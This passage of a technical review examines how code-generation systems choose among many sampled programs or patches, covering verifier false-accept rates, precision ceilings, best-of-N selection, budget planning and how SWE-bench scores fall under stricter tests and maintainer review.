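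Model-based judges help less when there is already evidence from running the code, which takes little compute to collect. He, Wang and colleagues gave three such judges the inputs and outputs that DiffCodeGen had collected. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench tasks solved.

| Model that wrote the programs | Clustering | Judge scoring each program | Judge comparing pairs | Reward model |
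|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.6 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.4 |

The judge was GPT-4.1-mini in every row. It clearly beat clustering only for programs written by GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model, so part of that gain may come from the judge being better at solving the problems. Comparing pairs of programs used about 100 million tokens per evaluation, seven times as many as scoring programs one at a time.

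### Choosing a patch for real software

Selection is harder in a large codebase because the public tests usually don't cover the new behaviour. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated attempts and has the model write a test script with every patch. The script should fail on the original code and pass on the patched version, and the model can revise both the script and the patch after seeing the results.

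Ten such attempts give ten patches and ten scripts. The software runs every script on every patch and keeps the three patches that pass the most. The model then writes and runs new tests to tell these three apart until it chooses one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole benchmark cost about $2,300, including $132 for selection. Selection recovered about half of the possible gain.

R2E-Gym, also from 2025, combined two trained verifiers, one that wrote and ran tests and one that scored the record of an agent's work. Its 32-billion-parameter agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. With 26 attempts, either verifier alone levelled off at about 43%, but the two together reached 51%. Each verifier can catch differences between patches that the other misses.

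More recent work often selects among patches from different agents. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used patches from systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Its selector edits the project's test suite for up to eight rounds, stopping once at least one test passes on some patches and fails on others. It can write new tests, correct outdated expectations and delete obsolete tests. A model then uses the differing results to choose a patch.

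For one issue in Sphinx, a documentation tool, the first three test suites all checked that no warning appeared, and every patch gave the same result. The software detected the repetition and directed the model to test something else. The next test checked the structure of the generated table of contents, and the results differed between patches.

With four agents, the full method submitted a correct patch for 84.2% of issues. Without these repeated rounds, a version that generated tests only once scored 75.0%. A random choice would have scored 79.2%, so choosing with poor tests was again worse than choosing at random. Choosing the patch that passed the most tests, instead of looking for tests that divide the patches, gave 80.8%. A judge that ran no tests scored between 78.6% and 79.2%, depending on the model.

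Yang and colleagues' PatchFusion chooses a patch without using tests or a model. It merges identical patches, groups those that edit the same files and use similar names, and picks a representative from the best-supported group. It can then rebuild that patch using only the small edits that appear in at least two candidates.

This last step can produce a correct patch even when every candidate is wrong. In one issue, Django started a database shell with an empty set of environment variables. The fix needed changes in two places. None of the six agents produced a working patch, though three made the first change correctly and three made the second. PatchFusion combined the two changes, and the result passed the hidden tests.

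The table compares results on SWE-bench Verified, except for one row from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 issues in other programming languages. For mixed pools, the pass@1 column gives the expected score from choosing at random.

| Selector | Candidates | pass@1 | pass@k | Submitted | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys | 10 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.8% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 48% |
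| Critic and comparator | 8 from GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 78% |
| TestGRAD | 4 agents | 79.2% | 87.0% | 84.2% | 64% |
| TestGRAD | 6 agents | 78.7% | 88.0% | 83.4% | 51% |
| PatchFusion | 6 agents | 77.6% | 88.6% | 85.2% | 69% |
| PatchFusion, Multilingual | 7 models | 70.8% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 47% |

Adding weaker agents to TestGRAD's pool raised coverage but lowered submitted accuracy. The fifth and sixth agents supplied a correct patch for another 1% of issues, but they also added more wrong patches to choose from. He, Zhou and colleagues identified four agents as the best number after scoring all six pool sizes on the benchmark, so the 64% share for four agents is somewhat inflated. The shares for two, three and five agents are 47%, 46% and 53%.

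PatchFusion's share includes patches it built itself rather than selected. Without the rebuilding step, it solved 421 issues on Verified instead of 426, and 230 on Multilingual instead of 236. With selection alone, the recovered shares are 60% and 35%.

A random choice is also an easy baseline to beat in a mixed pool, because someone with access to several agents would normally use the best one. PatchFusion solved 426 issues, and the best single agent solved 396. Measured against the best agent, PatchFusion recovered 64% of the possible gain on Verified and 40% on Multilingual. Ehrlich and colleagues added four leaderboard systems to their own candidates, which raised coverage to 80.8%. Their selector submitted a correct patch for 66.2% of issues, but the best system in the pool solved 62.8%, so the selector recovered only 19% of the possible gain.

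The published figures for TestGRAD are inconsistent about which agent is best. He, Zhou and colleagues report a gain of 5.0 points over what they describe as the strongest agent in the pool, which solves 79.2% of issues. But they also report that 82.8% of issues are solved by at least one of the first two agents and 76.8% by both. These two figures must have the same sum as the two agents' individual scores, so the second agent must solve 80.4%. The gain over the best agent is then 3.8 points.

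Agreement between agents may be a better sign of correctness on SWE-bench Verified than on new software. OpenAI found that leading models have memorized details of some of the benchmark's repairs. If several agents reproduce the same human fix, their patches will be correct and also similar, and PatchFusion relies on that similarity. Its lower share on Multilingual would fit this explanation, but that test also used other languages and models.

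PatchFusion seems to work less well when all the patches come from repeated attempts by a single model. On Defects4J, it was given ten patches per bug from one model. Choosing at random would have passed the tests for 47 bugs, and the published percentages imply that about 135 bugs had at least one passing patch. PatchFusion reached 87, a recovered share of about 45%, or 35% without the rebuilding step. The share of solvable bugs that it solved by selection fell from 68% with two samples to 58% with ten, because coverage grew faster than selection improved.

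Asking a model to write a new patch after reading the candidates worked much worse than asking it to choose one. When Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 396 issues by choosing and 317 by writing. Of the 500 patches it wrote, 96 were too badly formed to apply. When writing, it also failed on 126 of the 443 issues that had a correct patch among the candidates, usually because it wrote a different one.

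Even with a good selector, searching with a small model may cost about as much as using a stronger one. With one comparison vote per pair, the GPT-5.4 nano system solved 75.5% of issues at $0.97 per issue. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite 76.4% at $1.05 for Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that the two costs come from different settings, but search appears to have let the small model solve about as many issues as the larger one for about the same price.

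### Parallel attempts in laboratories' published scores

AI companies have used selection in their headline results. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how a system called o1-ioi performed on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. A hand-built procedure then clustered the programs by their outputs on generated inputs, ranked them and chose up to 50 to submit. Under the contest's rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

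A later model, o3, scored 396 with 50 submissions and without the hand-built procedure. It had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing its outputs with the fast one's. OpenAI still drew about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The result therefore shows that a stronger model could do without elaborate selection, but leaves open whether it needed repeated sampling. The contest also kept the best score among the submissions, which makes choosing 50 programs much easier than choosing one.

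Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified without parallel attempts and 82.0% with them. For the higher score, Anthropic discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The 82.0% is the accuracy of the patches it submitted, but without pass@k for the same attempts, we can't calculate how much of the gap between pass@1 and pass@k this selection recovered.

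## What false positives do to the gain

If a verifier accepts some wrong programs, extra attempts can raise the accuracy of submitted programs only up to a limit. That limit depends on both the verifier and how often the model is right, so the same tests may be adequate for an easy task and nearly useless for a hard one. If submitting a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts may be small even when computation is free.

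### Submitted accuracy on one task

Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct program with probability τ, the true-accept rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false-accept rate. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all:

`a = τp`

`s = a + f(1 − p)`

The software draws N independent candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. At least one candidate is accepted with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted program is correct with probability a/s. The chance of submitting a correct program, which Iyengar derives in a more general form for several models, is therefore

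`S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)`

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S_N approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. Drawing candidates one at a time and submitting the first accepted one gives the same result.

Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If p = 0.2, then a = 0.2 and s = 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the ceiling is 71%. The table compares this task with a harder one where p = 0.02.

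| Attempts | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Submitted accuracy, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Submitted accuracy, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 45% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 18% | 12% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 71% | 87% | 17% |

With three attempts on the easier task, false positives lower the success rate by only 4 points, from a possible 49%. With ten attempts they lower it by 20 points, and further attempts add almost nothing. On the harder task, the same tests limit the success rate to 17%, because only about two of every 100 programs are correct, and roughly ten of the 98 wrong ones also pass.

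Small searches are fairly safe with good tests. Iyengar proves that false positives can lower submitted accuracy by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false-accept rate. With three attempts and a false-accept rate of 1%, the loss is at most 3 points.

Rejecting correct programs limits the gain less than accepting wrong ones, because more attempts can make up for it. If the tests reject 20% of correct programs but never accept a wrong one, the ceiling is 100%, and the harder task reaches 80% after 100 attempts. If they accept every correct program but also 5% of wrong ones, the harder task's ceiling is 29%.

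*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) found the same asymmetry when many tasks share one budget of attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first success comes right after k failures is p(1 − p)^k, which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). A planner should therefore spend little of the budget on nearly hopeless tasks. Using a related model's past success rates to choose the next task raised the share of problems solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. This gain persisted when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

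The false-accept rate of real tests varies from task to task. Iyengar ran about 80,000 CodeContests programs and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few. Each task has its own ceiling, so a benchmark's average can keep rising slowly after its badly tested tasks have stopped improving.

### Why a weaker model may never catch up

Stroebl and colleagues measured these ceilings for models ranging from small open ones, such as CodeGen and Vicuna 7B, to GPT-4o. They used the ordinary HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the ground truth. For each model, they had at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They drew 1,000 per HumanEval task for one weak model, Command Light, because it so rarely produced a program that passed.

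With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy would equal the share of its passing programs that are correct, averaged over tasks. This share was lower for weaker models on both benchmarks, and for some it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

Their argument that extra attempts cannot close this gap has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Resampling submits a program because it passes the tests, and has no other way to separate correct programs from false positives.
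2. Drawing more programs doesn't change the share of passing programs that are correct, so submitted accuracy cannot exceed that share.
3. For some weak models, that share is lower than a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt.
4. Those weak models therefore cannot match the strong model at any budget.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to selectors that satisfy premise 1, and many use more information than whether a candidate passed or failed. For example, clustering candidates by their outputs on new inputs may separate A and C for `get_positive`, even though both passed the examples. Such a selector can exceed the ceiling set by the original tests, though it will have its own ceiling.

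Premise 2 follows from the success formula if the attempts are independent and the verifier stays the same. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about particular models and tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. After they removed faulty tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 remaining HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 remaining MBPP tasks.

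Better tests can therefore change the conclusion. For a task with p = 0.02, reducing the false-accept rate from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from 17% to 67%. The study shows that weak models can't catch up using HumanEval's few tests per task, but a team with a thorough test suite may get a different result. The study used human-written tests and removed tasks where correct programs failed them. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that model-written tests could widen the gap, but they did not check this.

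They also fitted a simple model of this limit for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It assumes that a single attempt has an 87% chance of being correct on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and a 13% chance on the remaining hard tasks. It also assumes that the tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. Under these assumptions, a single attempt is correct 56% of the time. Unlimited attempts raise this to 72% overall, with 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. A model that is correct on 75% of tasks in a single attempt would therefore still do better than Llama 3.1 8B with any number of attempts.

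False positives, the programs that passed only the ordinary tests, also followed style instructions less often than correct programs did when the prompt asked for a particular naming style, line length or commenting style. A false positive may therefore be harder to read as well as wrong.

### When a wrong program has a cost

Submitted accuracy counts a wrong program as no worse than none, but a program with a hidden bug may do more harm than a search that reports failure and leaves the work to a person. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a reward of 1, each wrong one a penalty, and each search that found no passing program a 0. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each number of attempts up to 200, they averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the same HumanEval programs.

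With a penalty of 4 for each false positive, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, because even the first attempt lost more than it gained on average. The calculation included no penalty for computation, so these limits come entirely from false positives.

On a single task, there is no reason to stop after a few attempts. Each additional attempt changes the expected reward by

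`(1 − s)^(N − 1) × (a − c(s − a))`

where c is the cost of a wrong submission and s − a is the chance that an attempt produces a false positive. The first factor is the chance that all earlier attempts were rejected. It shrinks with N but stays positive, so the sign of the change is the same for every attempt. If the first attempt is worth making, so is the hundredth. The condition is that the share of accepted programs that are correct must exceed c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1 and 80% when c = 4.

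The best number of samples can be finite when tasks differ in difficulty. One example is an equal mix of the two tasks above, with f = 10% and a wrong submission losing as much as a correct one gains.

| Attempts | Reward, p = 0.2 | Reward, p = 0.02 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | −0.078 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.206 | −0.147 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.269 | −0.207 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.346 | −0.308 | 0.019 |
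| 10 | 0.413 | −0.473 | −0.030 |

The average peaks at three attempts and is negative from seven onwards. Every attempt helps on easier tasks and hurts on harder ones, but easier tasks finish sooner. After three attempts, the software has found something to submit for 63% of easier tasks and 31% of harder ones. Harder tasks then make up 65% of those still running, so a fourth attempt lowers the average.

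Limiting attempts to three is a substitute for knowing which tasks are hard. A user who knew this could make unlimited attempts at the easier tasks and skip the harder ones, for an average reward of 0.214. This is seven times the best reward from a fixed number of attempts on every task.

HumanEval has this kind of mix. Stroebl and colleagues found that most of its tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model. In their simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of attempts is three when the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7, two when it is 1, and one when it is 2. At a penalty of 10, the best number is zero for almost every model they examined.

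They could not explain why the share of wrong submissions rose sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best number of attempts was much higher at low costs. The mixture above may explain the difference. A strong model solves its easy tasks almost immediately, leaving mostly hard ones, while a weaker model still has many moderately difficult tasks to solve after several attempts.

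### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more tests

Iyengar measured the link between capability and false positives differently, using the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval, this share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have more false positives, which is compatible with this result because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, and the tests accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's. Of the programs that pass, 12% are wrong for the weak model and 5% for the strong one. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is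 much more likely to pass.

Iyengar calls the result a replication, but it reuses the HumanEval and MBPP programs that Stroebl and colleagues released. It supports the claim that the pattern holds under a different analysis more strongly than the claim that it would appear in new samples. New runs of CodeContests programs against their public tests gave the same ordering, but for only three models.

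A likely explanation is that strong models rarely make mistakes that simple tests would catch, so their remaining mistakes are subtler. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar effect when language models were the verifiers. Weak models' wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, which made them easy to reject. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

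Iyengar found that for verifiers that give scores, the effect depends on the threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than those from Llama 3.1 8B. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only nine of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, right or wrong.

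This correction isn't available for ordinary tests, which have no threshold to adjust. With or without a threshold, a team that switches to a stronger model should measure the verifier's errors again, because the false-accept rate may be higher than it was with the old model.

### When more judges make things worse

A language model used as a judge can have a high false-accept rate. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At those rates, a task with p = 0.2 has a ceiling of 38%.

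If nine such judges made independent errors, a majority vote would accept about 15% of wrong answers and 99% of correct ones, which would raise the ceiling to 62%. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

A majority vote can even lower the ceiling. Let T be the share of correct programs that the vote accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The ceiling is then

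`pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)`

Iyengar points out that extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they increase F by a larger factor than T. Suppose 60% of wrong programs are convincing, and a judge accepts each of these 75% of the time and each of the other wrong programs 5% of the time. One judge then accepts 47% of wrong programs on average. A very large panel would almost always accept the convincing ones and reject the others, so it would accept 60% of wrong programs. Suppose also that judges always accept 90% of correct programs and always reject the rest, so extra votes don't change T. With p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

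But an increase in F doesn't always lower the ceiling. If each judge instead had a 60% chance of accepting each correct program, a large panel would accept almost all of them. The ceiling would rise from 46% to 53%, despite the same increase in false positives.

Iyengar tested this on answers from Llama 3.1 70B, taking each vote from a randomly chosen judge in a group of eight. On MATH-500, increasing the number of votes from one to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling barely changed, and submitted accuracy changed by less than half a point. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

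On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine votes reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased acceptance of correct ones. The accuracy of submitted answers rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. Across the tests, extra judges sometimes helped substantially, and the harm measured was mostly wasted computation. None of these tests involved code.

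A stricter rule is to require every judge to accept. In Iyengar's invented example, requiring three acceptances would cut false acceptances from 47% to 25% and raise the ceiling from 56% to 70%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) finds that errors shared by the judges limit this kind of rule too. If every judge would accept the same 10% of a model's wrong programs, adding judges cannot bring the false-accept rate below 10%. With p = 0.2, the ceiling is then at most 71%, even if the judges never reject a correct program. Adding judges also tends to make the rule reject more correct programs.

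The paper recommends measuring a verifier's blind spots on the generating model's own errors, because a verifier that easily catches artificial mistakes or another model's mistakes may still miss the ones its generator tends to make.

### Submitting the highest-scoring program

Many systems use best-of-N, which submits the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-N with drawing candidates until one scores above a threshold. They proved that, for a given task, the accuracy of both methods depends only on p and the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the threshold changes.

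With two candidates, the result is simple. Let AUC, the area under the curve, be the chance that a correct candidate scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. The gain over one attempt is

`p(1 − p) × (2 × AUC − 1)`

Choosing between two samples with a perfect verifier raises a task's pass rate by p(1 − p), which is pass@2 − pass@1. An imperfect verifier recovers a share of that gain equal to 2 × AUC − 1. Iyengar measured a within-task AUC of 0.75 for the model that scores R2E-Gym's patches on SWE-bench Verified, so choosing the better-scoring of two patches should recover about half of the possible gain.

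With many candidates, only the highest scores matter. Let m be the ratio of true-accept to false-accept rate at the strictest thresholds, which is the slope of the ROC curve where it starts. If this slope is finite, both methods approach the same limit:

`mp / (mp + 1 − p)`

With m = 10 and p = 0.2, the limit is again 71%. Resampling with a threshold reaches it with fewer candidates on average than best-of-N if the curve never becomes steeper as the threshold loosens. But resampling has to draw candidates one after another, while best-of-N can draw them all at once.

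Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, describe the verifier by the difference τ − f, known as Youden's index. For resampling until acceptance, their result can be rewritten as

`ceiling − p = p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s`

If a verifier accepts wrong programs as often as correct ones, the difference is zero and extra attempts don't help at all.

Unlike random choice among accepted programs, best-of-N can become less accurate on a single task as N grows, if the highest scores often go to wrong programs. Suppose 20% of sampled programs are correct (p = 0.2) and a judge scores each program low, high or very high. Of the correct programs, 90% score high and 10% very high. Of the wrong ones, 5% score high, 5% very high and the rest low. Submitting the top-scoring candidate gives an accuracy of 43% with three candidates and 57% with eight, but only 33%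 with a hundred. With a hundred candidates, at least one almost always scores very high, and two-thirds of the programs with that score are wrong.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a stricter threshold always selects programs that are more likely to be correct. They also show that performance with a few candidates doesn't determine performance with many. On one mathematics question, several verifiers had nearly equal accuracy with up to three candidates but diverged with more. So testing a verifier with three attempts can show whether it is good enough for three, but not whether thirty would be worthwhile. The experiments used mathematics problems, so they don't show how common the different curves are for code.

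The better selector varies by setting, so it has to be measured in each one. For R2E-Gym's patches, Iyengar found that with two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat using any fixed threshold. On MATH-500, a combined score from many verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for judges' votes. On GPQA, the same kind of score gave about 43%, while a single judge's vote gave 46% to 49%.

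A system can also use tests and scores together. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had small models check calculations by running code, discard answers that failed, and score the rest. They proved that, in a simplified case where half of all answers are correct, rejecting more wrong answers always improves best-of-N.

### Setting the budget from a pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses the success formula to plan which models to use, how many candidates to draw and how strictly to check them. It starts with a pilot of, say, 32 candidates per task, which people or stricter tests have labelled as correct or incorrect. From these labels, it estimates how p varies between tasks, how often the verifier makes each kind of error, and how often different models fail on the same tasks. It then predicts submitted accuracy for each possible plan and picks the best one within the budget.

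Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested its plans on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost compared with the best plan in hindsight.

| Decision | SPLIT | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates and judges, MATH-500 | 0.06 | 0.10 with one judge, 1.69 with nine |
| Candidates and judges, GPQA | 0.02 | 2.58 with one judge, 3.84 with nine |
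| Threshold for patches, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | 2.62 with a threshold of 0.5, 3.58 with no verifier |
| Models and candidates, CodeContests | 0.62 | 0.94 with the strongest model, 2.33 with an equal mix |

With a version suited to each setting, SPLIT scored 0.02 to 0.8 points below the best plan, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every issue lost 2.36 points, and a version that chose between error models automatically lost 0.56.

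A fixed threshold can fail when there are few attempts. With only one attempt per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there were no others to submit. SPLIT used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

SPLIT can choose a good plan without accurate forecasts. On CodeContests, its largest forecasting errors averaged 3 to 9 points, depending on the budget, but the errors were similar for all the plans, so it still ranked them nearly correctly.

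The formula also implies that when the software will submit a random accepted program, drawing more programs after the first acceptance cannot improve the expected result. In simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first acceptance saved 5% to 25% of the budget. Using the saved budget on tasks with no accepted program raised submitted accuracy by 0.56 points on average.

A simpler approach is to measure accuracy at several budgets and stop where it levels off. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined best-of-N curves for 185 sets of scored answers. The median curve came within about 3 points of its best value by ten candidates. But establishing a whole curve with confidence takes a lot of data. For 100 questions and every budget up to 64, a standard method needed 192,000 answers for a margin of about 3 points, while their own method needed about 79,000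 in one study.

Any pilot needs labels that are more reliable than the verifier. A team with thorough tests for every task would use them in the search, so a pilot is most useful when a team can carefully check only a sample of its tasks. The sample also has to resemble the tasks and models the team will use later. When Iyengar used the oldest SWE-bench systems to forecast how many issues a pool of later systems would solve, small pilots led to large underestimates.

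## Whether the gains survive stricter scoring

The tests that score a benchmark can be wrong in the same ways as the tests that guide a search. Several groups have re-scored old submissions with better tests and found that many of the patches that had passed were incorrect. But nearly all of these groups re-scored only one patch per agent and task, so there is little direct evidence of how much of the gain from extra attempts remains under stricter scoring.

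### Why weak tests can inflate pass@k more than pass@1

Suppose a model can't solve a task, but 5% of its wrong programs pass the scoring tests. Its apparent pass@1 on that task is 5%. Each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass, so its apparent pass@10 is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Both true values are zero, so the 35-point gain comes entirely from tests that accept wrong programs.

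If the tests accept every correct program and a share f of wrong ones, then

`inflation of pass@k = (1 − p)^k × (1 − (1 − f)^k)`

The first factor is the chance that all k programs are wrong, and the second is the chance that at least one of them passes anyway. The table gives the inflation in percentage points when f is 5%.

| Attempts | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
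| 3 | 14.3 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 14.0 | almost 0 |

Extra attempts make the error smaller on tasks that the model usually solves, because one of them will probably be correct. They make it larger on tasks that the model rarely or never solves, and these tasks supply most of the gain at large k.

Tests that are too strict can also exaggerate the gain. Suppose 60% of attempts are correct, but only 30% of the correct ones happen to match a detail that the tests require. Apparent pass@1 is then 18% and apparent pass@10 is 86%, a gain of 68 points. The true gain is only 40 points, from 60% to almost 100%.

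### Unstable and malformed tests

Brown and colleagues ran into both problems while measuring coverage. In SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 tasks had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch. On 30 of those, even the official repair sometimes failed the tests. Two tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort the items passes on some runs and fails on others.

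Flaky tests are especially harmful when there are many attempts. If a wrong patch passes 10% of the time and 250 such patches are tested once each, at least one will almost certainly pass. For tasks with flaky tests, Brown and colleagues therefore ran the tests 11 times and took the majority result. This lowers each wrong patch's chance of passing to about 0.03%, and the chance that any of the 250 passes to about 7%.

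They also recalculated coverage without the 34 tasks and found the same trend. This is one of the few times researchers have re-scored pass@k itself. But the recalculation addresses only unstable tests, so a wrong patch that passes on every run still counts as a success.

The CodeContests tests had the opposite fault of rejecting correct programs. Of 122 problems with Python solutions listed as correct in the dataset, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem description specifies a positive number. On these problems, repeated sampling helps partly by giving a model more chances to write a correct program that also happens to produce the expected output, as in the 60% example above.

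### Adding tests to SWE-bench

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. The model chose the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belonged before writing the tests. *UTBoost* ran them on the official repair and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

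One task is to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data. The original test removes the x and y values from the same rows. UTBoost added a test where only an x value is missing, and a patch from an IBM agent stopped with an error on that test.

The new tests exposed weaknesses in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On those 26 tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also repaired the software that reads the test logs, which had sometimes mistaken a test's description for its name. That repair exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the two corrections exposed 169.

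Most scores changed little. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the second agent, which fell from 54.2%. UTBoost needs a passing patch to compare with the official repair, so it can only check tasks that at least one agent has apparently solved.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found far more errors by having GPT-5 write tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines connected to the repair that existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch the ones that still passed. This resembles the attacker in AdverMCTS, except that GPT-5 had access to the official repair.

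The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents, or 20%. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the average fall was 16.5 points, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

Yu, Cao and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete repairs. They also inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests were too strict because they required details of the official repair. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the scores above. Without these corrections, the average fall is 11.2 points.

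Even after these corrections, it can be hard to say whether a patch is wrong. One Django issue is a request to pass a database password through an environment variable. The official fix converts the password to text, and 25 patches that don't do this fail when the password is a number. That would be a real crash, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. The 20% figure therefore depends partly on how much a programmer should foresee.

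### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch can pass thorough tests and still not be good enough for the project. In a study reported in March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the hidden tests.

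Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so the researchers also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers used this figure as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points below their test scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points below without the adjustment. These gaps imply that roughly 58% of attempts passed the tests and 23% were acceptable to maintainers, or 33% after adjustment.

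Some of the rejected patches were false positives that didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than the Claude models'.

The researchers don't conclude that the models can't write acceptable patches. A human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch, but the agents had only one chance, and better prompts might have fixed many of the problems. The review also covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects and one scaffold. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, though they knew the patches had passed tests. The researchers also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because a project would normally require them.

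A search that uses only tests to choose among patches has no way to identify which passing patches maintainers would accept. If half the passing patches are acceptable, a random choice among them will be acceptable half the time. Extra attempts would help more if the selector also judged code quality, but this was not tested in the study.

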